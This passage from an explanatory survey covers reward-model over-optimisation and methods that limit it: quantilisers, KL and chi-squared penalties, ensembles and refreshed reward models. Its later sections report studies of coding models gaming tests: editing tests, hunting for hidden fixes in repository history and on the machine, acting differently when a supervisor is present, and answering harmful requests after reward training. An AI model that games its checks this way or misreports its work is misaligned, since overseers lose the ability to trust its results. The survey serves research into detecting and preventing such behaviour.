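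Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the proxy noticeably sooner. It started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

In these experiments, the KL penalty acted like early stopping, making the policy stop moving sooner. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores but no measurable advantage in gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

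Gao and colleagues' formula suggests a benefit from training new reward models during optimisation. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons at each stage, the predicted gold score is βd ln k higher than with a single reward model. This assumes that α and β stay the same throughout and that the distances add up. They had not tested either assumption, and the formula must break down once the stages become very short.

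### The same rise and fall with other proxies

Some training methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on the comparisons, making preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with DPO and two related methods, using GPT-4 to judge summaries. When the limit on KL was loose, most runs did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data.

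Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form they had used for best-of-n. The shape of the decline is therefore less certain than the fact that it occurs. However, the largest model Rafailov and colleagues tested showed little or no decline with one of the three methods.

A proxy can also be a simple formula, such as ROUGE, which scores a summary by how much its wording overlaps with a human-written one. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, ROUGE agreed with human judges on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from ordinary models. Agreement fell to about 50%, or chance level, on summaries from a model trained with human feedback. Selecting summaries by ROUGE also stopped improving their quality sooner, and at a lower level, than selecting them by a reward model.

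Developers now often use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking an answer. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31% after about 240 training steps and averaged 28% between steps 400 and 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In a science experiment, the gold score fell 22 percentage points from its peak.

### How the amount of data limits the gain

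Gao and colleagues left open how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the gain grows in proportion to √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the furthest the policy may move from its starting point.

They derive this from a simple model in which every possible response has a gold score drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response has a probability p of being relevant to a given prompt, and the starting policy chooses among the relevant ones without any information about their scores. A policy that uses the comparisons can then improve on the starting policy by at most

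σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof establishes one limit from the KL budget and another from the data. Aouad and colleagues derive the first from the fact that very high scores are rare under the starting policy, so a policy must move far from it to produce them often. A standard inequality shows that the average gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

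The number of comparisons limits how far the policy can improve on an average response. M comparisons can cover at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those is no better than average. Even if the comparisons revealed the exact scores of the responses they covered, the policy could only pick the best of about 2pM draws from a normal distribution, which is on average no more than about σ√(2 ln(2pM)) above the mean.

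A policy can come fairly close to the combined limit. M comparisons are enough to rank about √(2M) responses completely by comparing every pair. The policy can then take the highest-ranked relevant response from as large a random sample as the KL budget allows. When data are the constraint, this achieves at least about 1/√2 of the upper limit for large M, because the logarithm of √M is half that of M. Aouad and colleagues proved that the same holds when the comparisons contain random mistakes, although it may require more data.

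Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the ceiling slowly. Leaving p aside, squaring the number of comparisons doubles ln M, which raises the ceiling by a factor of √2, or about 41%. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a million to get that improvement, and a trillion to get it again.

The formula also shows how the KL budget should depend on the amount of data. The two limits are about equal when K is ln(pM). A smaller budget keeps the policy from using all the information in the comparisons, while a larger one risks over-optimisation because the data cannot guide the extra movement. Nobody knows p for a real language task, so the rule is more useful for adjusting an existing budget than for choosing one. Whatever p is, ten times as many comparisons justify increasing the budget by about 2.3 nats, which for best-of-n means ten times as many draws.

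To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had a language model write 600 responses to each. They paired these responses into 300,000 comparisons and trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of them. They then recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached at any n on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each.

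For the smallest proxies, a straight line in √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M. The line in √ln M also explained at least 97% of the variation for the larger proxies, and about 95% or more when added random errors changed a third of the labels.

A line in ln M, without the square root, fit almost as well. It explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxies, and slightly more than √ln M did when their labels were noisy. For the larger proxies with noise-free labels, √ln M fit better by a statistically significant margin. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that returns to data diminish roughly logarithmically, but weaker evidence for the square root. Because the fitted lines include a free constant, they test the shape of the relationship but not the predicted 41% rise.

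The theory limits the improvement but does not explain why the gold score falls after its peak. In the case that Aouad and colleagues constructed to come close to the limit, each response's proxy score equals its expected gold score given the comparisons, so optimising the proxy harder cannot reduce the expected gold score. Real reward models lack this property, and the theorems about heavy tails and dependent errors describe some ways their errors can make the gold score fall.

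The study by Aouad and colleagues has two further gaps that matter in practice. They did not train any policies, but used best-of-n and an approximation to reinforcement learning that gives more weight to high-scoring responses from a fixed sample. They also left testing the law on human preferences to future work.

### A learned verifier compared with running the program

When the candidates are programs, designers can sometimes run each one and check its output instead of relying on a learned proxy. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) compared the two approaches on tiny programs built from six operations, such as adding one or squaring. A program's true score was the share of eight test inputs for which it gave the right output. One verifier measured this score by running the program. The other estimated it with a simple statistical model, trained on 1,000 scored programs,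 that used only the program's length, its operations and which operations were adjacent.

A program drawn at random scored 0.08 on average over 60 tasks. Selecting programs by execution raised the score steadily as n grew, to 0.83 at n = 2,048. With the learned verifier, the true score peaked near n = 512 and fell to 0.10 at n = 2,048, barely above the random baseline, even though the verifier's own scores kept rising. Execution could not mislead the search here because it measured the true goal exactly. The tests that developers use to train coding models are less complete, and models can learn to exploit them.

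The collapse did not recur in a larger experiment with ten operations and about 10 billion possible programs. Reddy and Karmakar had predicted that a weak learned verifier would collapse again, but its score levelled off, at 0.19 for n = 256 and 0.18 for n = 4,096. A stronger learned verifier kept improving and reached 0.36. But both fell further behind execution as n grew. The stronger one achieved 94% of execution's score when n was small and 59% at n = 4,096.

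A stronger judge also degraded less on real code. Reddy and Karmakar had two language models rate solutions to short Python problems without running them. As n rose from 2 to 32, the scores of the weaker judge's selections fell from 84% to 73% of the best achievable score. The stronger judge's selections fell from 86% to 82%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

Reinforcement learning did much more damage. Reddy and Karmakar trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 steps against a fixed learned reward model. Its true score, measured by running the code, rose to 0.62 and then fell to 0.06, while its answers shrank to about 17 tokens. A matching model trained on execution results also fell, from a peak of 0.69 to a final score of 0.46, so over-optimisation of the learned reward may not explain all of the first model's fall. Each figure comes from a single training run.

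### What a stand-in for people cannot show

When a gold model defines the true goal, an experiment can only detect over-optimisation that lowers the gold score. If a policy finds responses that both the proxy and the gold model overrate, the result looks like an improvement. Gao and colleagues caution that their results might not carry over to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated. They consider it a more important omission that a gold model cannot measure the harm from optimising for mistaken human choices.

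A model's judgements are also more consistent than people's, which can hide over-optimisation altogether. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) used comparisons from three sources: people, a varied pool of simulated annotators with added random errors, and GPT-4 with a single prompt. As optimisation increased, results improved and then got worse with the first two sources, but showed no decline with single-prompt GPT-4. With single-prompt GPT-4, best-of-1,024 also looked much better than reinforcement learning, contrary to the results with people.

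GPT-4 nevertheless agreed with the majority of human judges 68% of the time, compared with 65% for the simulated pool. A stand-in for human judges can therefore match their choices well and still be a poor guide to how far a developer can safely optimise. The researchers suspect that people's inconsistency causes part of the decline by making reward models less accurate. It cannot be the only cause, because Gao and colleagues saw a decline with perfectly consistent labels. Their proxies were much smaller than the gold model, and this difference alone may have produced enough errors to cause the decline.

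The simulated pool was the most realistic stand-in for human annotators, but reinforcement learning on its comparisons did not make people prefer the model's answers more often. They chose them over a reference model's 43% of the time, about the same as the 44% before this training. Training on GPT-4's more consistent comparisons raised the figure to 50%, and training on comparisons from people raised it to 55%.

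## Methods that limit how hard a proxy is optimised

Optimising a proxy often helps up to a point and then does harm, so designers who cannot perfect the proxy can limit how hard they optimise it. Most methods start from a *base policy*, such as a language model before reinforcement learning or a record of how people act, and restrict how far the optimised policy may depart from it. Others lower the proxy score where it looks unreliable, or correct the proxy during optimisation.

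### Early stopping and KL budgets

The simplest method is early stopping, or ending optimisation before performance on the true goal declines. Developers save copies of a policy at intervals during training, have people judge a sample of outputs from each copy, and keep the best one. With best-of-n, they can compare several values of n in the same way. Early stopping doesn't require a theory of the proxy's errors, but outputs must be judged against the true goal because the proxy score usually keeps rising after performance on that goal peaks.

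A KL budget sets the limit in advance, either as a maximum divergence or through a penalty in the reward. The right budget depends on the reward model, and in the analysis by Aouad and colleagues it grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A penalty can also reduce performance. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues trained policies against single reward models that had learned from data with a quarter of the labels wrong. A KL penalty stopped the over-optimisation only at a coefficient of 0.2, which substantially reduced final performance. A KL limit can also fail when rewards are heavy-tailed, because it allows very large increases in the probability of rare outputs.

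### Quantilisers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a stricter limit. Her *quantiliser* ranks the actions a base policy might take by their proxy scores, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random in proportion to the base policy's probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the base policy, and as q approaches 0 it picks the highest-scoring action the base policy might take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of the proposal, suggests a base policy that weights actions by how likely a person is to take them. Cutting cancer rates by spreading another fatal illness might score well on a carelessly chosen proxy, but people would so rarely do it that a quantiliser would be unlikely to choose it.

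*Embedded Agency* compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely to be safe, even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten.

The guarantee follows from the definition. Suppose the base policy takes action a with probability D(a), and the proxy overlooks some harm C(a), which is never negative. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q, so choosing only among them multiplies the probability of each by 1/q. An action that straddles the cut-off rises by less, and all the others fall to zero. The quantiliser's probabilities Q(a) are therefore never more than D(a)/q, which gives

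expected harm = Σ Q(a)C(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)C(a).

The last sum is the base policy's expected harm, so q = 0.01 allows at most a hundredfold increase. The designer does not need to know which actions are harmful or how large the proxy's errors are. The bound holds even if all the harm lies in the highest-scoring actions. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected proxy score.

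Any method that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy has the same bound on expected harm. Best-of-n also has a bound, because it picks one of n draws from the base policy, and that draw cannot do more expected harm than all n together. Best-of-100 and a quantiliser with q = 0.01 can therefore each do at most 100 times the base policy's expected harm. Within that limit, the quantiliser's choice is on average at the 99.5th percentile of proxy scores, slightly above the 99th for best-of-100.

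A quantiliser with q = 0.01 can make accidents up to 100 times as likely as under its base policy, so it offers little protection when the base policy is already risky. If people cause a serious accident once in 10,000 actions, a quantiliser that imitates them could cause one in every 100. To guarantee fewer than one accident in a million actions, the designer would need a base policy that causes fewer than one in 100 million. Confirming that rate from records alone would take about 300 million actions without an accident.

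The bound also weakens quickly when a system makes many choices in sequence. For example, a trading system might crash a market only if it makes a certain reckless trade five days in a row. If a human trader makes that trade on one day in 1,000, independently each day, the chance of a crash in a given five-day period is one in 10¹⁵. A system that quantilises each day's choice with q = 0.01 could make the trade on one day in ten, which raises the chance to one in 100,000. The crash is then ten billion times more likely, even though each daily choice stays within the hundredfold cap.

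Designers can avoid this by quantilising whole sequences of actions, so that the cap applies to the entire run. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* takes a similar approach to sequential decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the policy, so the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. However, the gain is much smaller than when each action is quantilised separately. Suppose daily profits are independent and normally distributed over 250 trading days. Choosing from the top 1% of each day's options gains about 670 daily standard deviations over the year, compared with about 42 when choosing from the top 1% of year-long sequences of actions.

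The proof also assumes that the proxy can miss harms but not benefits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) analyses what happens without this assumption. A base policy may look harmless on average only because hidden benefits offset hidden harms, and a quantiliser might keep the harms and lose the benefits. If the proxy can miss benefits of up to c, the guaranteed performance falls by a further c(1/q − 1), or 99c when q = 0.01. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only imitating the base policy carries any guarantee.

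Carey tested quantilisers on three simple control tasks. The proxy rewarded a car for moving right instead of reaching a finishing line, a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a pinball player for a score it could raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three tasks, and the quantilisers did better on the true goal. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only in pinball. Carey points out that the quantilisers had only a sample of demonstrations, so they could only approximate the ideal policy. In pinball, the top 1% of the 380 demonstrations would be about four demonstrations.

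### Limiting large changes in probability

KL, chi-squared divergence and a probability cap all depend on the ratio between an output's new probability and its old one. KL uses only the logarithm of this ratio, so the rare exploits described earlier barely increase it. Chi-squared divergence, by contrast, uses the ratio itself, and a cap limits the ratio's largest value.

A chi-squared penalty limits the effect of extreme scores much more than a KL penalty does. Suppose one output scores ten points above average and the penalty has a strength of one point. A KL penalty lets that output become up to 22,000 times more likely, because it multiplies probabilities by an exponential of the score. Under the version of the chi-squared penalty in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), the multiplier rises linearly with the score and is about 11, provided that no output scores more than a point below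 average.

The same paper uses this penalty to fix a problem with best-of-n, which optimises harder as it draws more outputs. Its method, *inference-time pessimism*, sets the number of draws and the strength of the penalty separately, so a developer can use more computing time without increasing the optimisation pressure. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) points out that such methods still depend on a base policy that produces good answers often enough for sampling to find them.

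### Penalties on the states a policy visits

When a system acts over many steps, small changes in its actions can add up to a very different outcome. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give the example of a simulated insulin controller whose proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step would incur only a small penalty for changing its actions, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

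Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise changes in the *occupancy measure*, which is the share of time a policy spends in each state, or in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. They also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a general lower bound on the true reward, whereas a chi-squared penalty on occupancy can:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

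Here r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, and each gain is in standard deviations of its own reward under the base policy. The bound holds because the proxy is the sum of a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder has variance 1 − r², so a policy change with divergence χ² can raise its average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the remainder can account for at most 0.6, so a proxy gain of 0.9 implies a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375.

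Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin control. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short journeys. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block a motorway's on-ramp so that traffic already on the motorway could move faster. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and numbers closer to zero are better.

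| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The occupancy penalty achieved most of the possible improvement in insulin control but little in the pandemic task. A version that counted only states did better in the pandemic task (−10.68) but worse in the traffic task (−2.18). In a test with a language model, the base policy scored 16.37. Optimising without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while the chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94 and the KL penalty to 16.81. Laidlaw and colleagues note that penalising states and penalising outputs are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single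 response. The distinction matters for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

Nobody can calculate the occupancy penalty exactly in a complex environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained another network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimated the divergence from its output. They also reported results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, although a designer would not normally know which strength that is. The theory suggests a strength proportional to √(1 − r²), but r is hard to estimate when errors are rare. If a sample contained no errors, the formula would set the penalty to zero.

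### Pessimistic scores and ensembles

A designer can also change the proxy so that uncertain options score lower. The usual way is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five models give one answer scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9, and all give another answer 4.6. The first answer has the higher mean, 5 to 4.6. The second has the higher lowest score, 4.6 to 4, and also scores higher when half the variance is subtracted from the mean, 4.6 to 3.

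Coste and colleagues built each ensemble from five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. With best-of-n up to 12,500 draws, the two pessimistic rules showed no over-optimisation, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, while the mean showed some with those noisy labels. All three rules improved final performance over a single reward model, by roughly 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules alone reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large.

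Pessimism based on disagreement fails when every model makes the same mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles generalised better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in the final stage of training, as Coste and colleagues' models did. Both kinds did better than single models, but policies still exploited errors that all members shared. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a formal account of this. As an ensemble grows, the resulting policy approaches the one that is best for the members' average reward. If that average is biased, adding members brings the policy closer to the optimum for that biased reward.

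Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared error reduces an ensemble's value. If J judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, they reduce the variance of the error as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. At ρ = 0.5, four judges are worth 1.6 and a hundred are worth just under 2. In their tests with real reward models, four judges were worth about 1.5.

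That still gives some protection. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the score of the output chosen from n candidates exceeds its quality by at most √(2v ln n) on average, apart from any constant offset, where v describes the spread of the ensemble's error. Reducing v by a factor of 1.5 lets ln n grow by the same factor without raising the bound, so an ensemble equivalent to 1.5 judges could choose among 1,000 outputs with the same bound that a single judge has for 100.

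However the designer measures disagreement between judges, it cannot reveal an error they all share. If an answer were one point worse and every judge overrated it by one more point, their scores would stay the same. Detecting a shared error requires evidence other than the judges' scores, such as an exact test of whether the answer is right.

The advantage of pessimistic rules over the plain mean is also uncertain. Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, but the mean score picked one for only 10%, and none of the other rules did significantly better. A single judge did about 3 percentage points worse than the full ensemble, averaged over all five judges. The experiment could easily have missed an advantage that appears under stronger optimisation pressure, because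 the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems and 32 draws is light pressure compared with 12,500.

Other recent work has given pessimism a stronger theoretical basis or applied it in new settings. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) should replace the single reward with a probability distribution over rewards. One of its approaches assumes an unfavourable distribution close to the estimated one. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, this amounts to subtracting a multiple of the variance, as Coste and colleagues did. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several policies directly on comparisons, works out the reward each one implies, and uses the lowest. Neither approach removes the problem of shared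 errors.

### Refreshing the reward model

The methods described so far keep the proxy fixed during optimisation, so a longer search is more likely to find its errors. Developers can instead collect new comparisons of the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model on them. If the policy has begun to exploit an error, the new data will include examples of it, and their labels can correct the reward model. The result depends on whether retraining corrects errors as fast as the policy finds new ones.

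Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose the better answer in each pair, and a new 70-million-parameter reward model was trained on these choices. After one round, the gold score turned negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at large distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

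Keeping all the old comparisons worked better than using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds was not significantly better than using only the latest one, but ensembles came closer to the best method when the reward models had 160 million parameters.

The starting point for each round mattered just as much. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by returning to the original policy each time and optimising it against the improved reward model. When they continued from the previous round's policy, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, partly because its outputs had become less varied. Gao and colleagues' formula for refreshing in stages predicted steady gains from continuing. The prediction and the result are not directly comparable, because the formula assumes that each stage covers only part of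 the distance, whereas Wolf and colleagues optimised for 6,000 steps in every round. Stopping each round earlier might have left the policy in a state that the new reward model could still improve.

The gold model in this experiment gave consistent labels. Human judges may repeat the same mistake in every round, and then the new data will reinforce it.

### What the designer must already know

The methods differ mainly in the knowledge they demand before or during optimisation.

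| Method | What the designer must know | What the designer need not know |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | How well outputs meet the true goal at several points | What kind of errors the proxy makes |
| KL budget | How far the policy can safely move | The true quality of each new output |
| Quantiliser or probability cap | A base policy with very low expected harm | The size or location of the proxy's errors |
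| Penalty on visited states | A good base policy and the proxy's correlation with the true reward under it | How the proxy behaves far from the base policy |
| Pessimistic ensemble | That the reward models make different errors | Which model is wrong about which output |
| Refreshed reward model | How to label new outputs correctly | Which errors the policy will find next |

Early stopping and refreshing are practical for ordinary chatbot answers because developers can often judge new outputs and discard a bad policy. If an agent's first serious mistake could be irreversible, the limit must work before anyone sees the mistake, so a safe base policy is much more valuable. But a cap limits good actions as much as bad ones. If the base policy would produce a brilliant plan once in a billion attempts, a cap with q = 0.01 lets the agent produce it at most once in ten million.

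## What training against exploitable tests does to current models

Developers now train coding models largely by reinforcement learning against software tests. Each task gives the model a snapshot of a software project, a description of a bug or missing feature, and tools for reading files and running commands. Hidden tests check the result, and the model receives a reward if the tests pass. No person has to judge the code, so developers can run a very large number of tasks.

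A set of tests is still a proxy for the goal in real software, which is code that works in every case, because the tests cover only the cases somebody wrote down. If the tests check a sorting function on three lists, a function that recognises those lists and returns stored answers will pass. A model can also change the tests, end the program with a success signal before any test runs, or find a copy of the official solution.

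Training reinforces such tricks just as it would reinforce real solutions. A common method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), has the model attempt each task several times. Each attempt's credit is the number of standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average. Suppose an attempt earns 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and that seven honest attempts fail while an eighth passes by a trick. The trick gets a credit of about +2.6 and each honest attempt gets about −0.4. If all eight had passed, each would get zero and the model would learn nothing from the task. Tricks therefore gain most on tasks that the model cannot yet solve honestly.

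### Searching for the answer

Many training tasks come from the history of public software projects, and a carelessly built task may still contain the later change that fixed the bug. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) examined what current models do when they cannot look up the fix. Gui took 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, none of them from public benchmarks. He removed all later history, blocked internet access and let the models read files but not change them. Each model attempted each task three times.

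The eight models were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and its Flash version, Kimi K2.7 and K3, MiMo V2.6 Flash, and MiniMax M2.7 and M3.1 Flash. Nearly all tried to recover the answer. They typically started with an honest attempt and began searching when they got stuck. They looked first for later changes in the project's history, then for deleted material in its internal storage, and finally for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests elsewhere on the machine. Gui did not count routine browsing of the history, or remembering a fix from training, as cheating.

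In one run, DeepSeek identified the task as a benchmark in its visible reasoning and guessed that the original repository might still contain the fix. It wrote its own plan only after a long search failed. GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that the public version of FFmpeg contained a fix and tried to download it. When that failed, it worked out a fix from the code. An attempt to look up the answer therefore does not show that a model was unable to solve the problem.

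MiniMax M3.1 Flash tried to cheat on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, while Kimi K2.7 was flagged on only one. That task was a build failure, where inspecting the installed packages is normal. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran as a baseline, was flagged only on that task out of all 20. He concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the cheating that users had reported in earlier ones. He did not test the Qwen models, or OpenAI's models, which were incompatible with his software.

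Models searched for the answer more often as tasks got harder. Gui measured difficulty by how much the reward varied between repeated runs, since tasks that a model sometimes solves are at the edge of its ability. No model searched for the answer on two of the simplest tasks, which were correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label. Seven of the eight models did so on an LLVM task whose reward was among the more variable. The trend covers only 20 tasks, and the measure is imperfect because a task that a model always fails shows no variation in reward.

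Gui attributes this shortcut to training environments that leaked the answer. That fits his observations that different models used similar sequences of commands, kept searching where no answer existed, and searched mostly when honest work had stalled, which is when GRPO would have rewarded a successful search most. But he inferred this without access to the models' training. The models might also have learned from general training text how people build benchmarks. And an engineer asked to fix a bug might reasonably check whether somebody had already fixed it, unless told not to. Gui cites other audits in which naming the forbidden routes in the prompt made such attempts less common.

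### More training on the same reward

If a model has learned a bad shortcut, more reinforcement learning might lead it to something better. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested this in gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves one square at a time. Each map has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden score that measures what the designers want. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward.

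In one map, an agent is supposed to complete laps of a track and earns a reward for entering certain squares in the right direction, but it can also earn rewards by stepping on and off the same square. Before training, the models scored near the bottom on both the observed reward and the hidden score. After training, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models had an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, although an agent that completed laps could have scored about 50.

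In another map, taking a shortcut is penalised only when a supervisor is present, but the designers want the agent to avoid it always. Two of the three 7-billion-parameter runs ended with an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25 before its training budget ran out. Training improved the hidden score here, but it also created a gap between the two measures.

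Çağatan and Zhao tried giving credit for individual steps, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their own past moves and rewarding more varied outputs. None of these methods closed the gap. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a lack of exploration, because the models were competent enough to find a rewarding shortcut at once and so never tried the intended route.

The rewards seem to be an equally important cause. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model tested without further training, completed laps and had a hidden score of 48. Its observed reward was 24, barely more than the 22 that the small models received for stepping back and forth. On the other map, the shortcut gets more reward than the intended behaviour whenever the supervisor is away. More exploration would be unlikely to teach the intended behaviour reliably if that behaviour gets barely more reward than the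 alternative, or less.

Their explanation fits a third map better. In that map, the observed reward matched the goal, but most trained models learned to walk into water because drowning ended the episode before many step penalties built up. One 14-billion-parameter run learned to reach the goal. In a fourth map, also with a matching reward, training worked at every model size.

### Whether a trained character holds

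Developers also try to give models stable values before or alongside this kind of training. They often use a constitution, a document that states how the model should behave and sometimes why. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied what happens when later training rewards a model for breaking its constitution.

They started from gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. Their constitutions had five rules: never game an evaluation, be honest, avoid harm, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The original model didn't favour America or prefer those cheeses, so the last two rules made it clear whether the training had worked. In the *assigned-rules* constitution, the rules applied only because the document said so. In the *value-grounded* one, the other four rules followed from loyalty to America. A third version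 gave no reasons.

In training, each model first read synthetic documents that described the rules in practice. It then learned from its own answers to relevant questions, which it had written while shown the constitution and which were filtered for consistency with it. Finally, it had 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which a Claude model judged whether its answers followed the constitution. By the end, the models almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies.

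They also cheated less on School of Reward Hacks, a set of tasks, mostly writing, whose prompts include an exploitable grading rule. In one, the model is asked to write a thank-you note and told that its score will depend on how many phrases like "grateful" the note contains. But they cheated about as often as the original model on a set of harder coding tasks.

Khursheed and colleagues then trained the original model and the first two character-trained models on coding tasks, all with exploitable tests. Some were competitive programming problems with tests the model could see and sometimes edit. In others, the model had to rewrite part of a software library while the original, which it was forbidden to use, was still installed. Each run had 50 steps, with 40 tasks per step and eight attempts at each task.

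They measured cheating with new tasks from ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the task description. An honest solution cannot pass these tests, so every pass is a hack. They also prompted the models to stop and report any faulty tests. The table gives the hack rates on short programming problems.

| Model | Before | After ordinary coding training | After exploitable coding training |
|---|---|---|---|
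| Original gpt-oss-20b | 3% | not tested | 38% |
| Assigned rules | 0.5% | 0.5% | 52% |
| Value-grounded rules | below 6.4% | 6.4% | 13% |

The ordinary training used bug-fixing tasks in which the model could not edit the tests to pass them. It produced much less hacking, so the exploitable tests were responsible for most of the increase. The difference between the two character-trained models was within the variation between repeated runs, so the value-grounded model's 13% may not reflect partial protection. The 52% is an average of only two runs, because a third run damaged the model's output format. Each constitution also went through character training only once.

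Rewarding models for following the constitution during the exploitable training reduced cheating on one benchmark but not on another. Khursheed and colleagues added constitution questions to every training step, including some about not gaming a metric. The answers made up about a quarter of the text the model generated. The models still hacked the ImpossibleBench tasks at least as much as models given ordinary chat questions instead. On School of Reward Hacks, however, the two models cheated on 26% and 24% of tasks, compared with 37% for both after the chat questions. The constitution training seems to have helped on tasks that resembled it, while the models learned a different habit for coding. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that constitution training might work better in coding environments or as a larger share of the training.

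Some of the earlier character survived. Even after training against exploitable tests with nothing mixed in, the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the original on School of Reward Hacks. They also mostly kept their cheese preferences. Their preference for America often weakened, but it also weakened after training that did not reward breaking any rule.

A second experiment rewarded the models for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests of this kind, and the character-trained models to 60%. After 120 steps, both rates were about 90%. Rewarding the models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the change, but the rate still reached 65%. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm resisted about as well at first, so that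 rule did not cause the delay.

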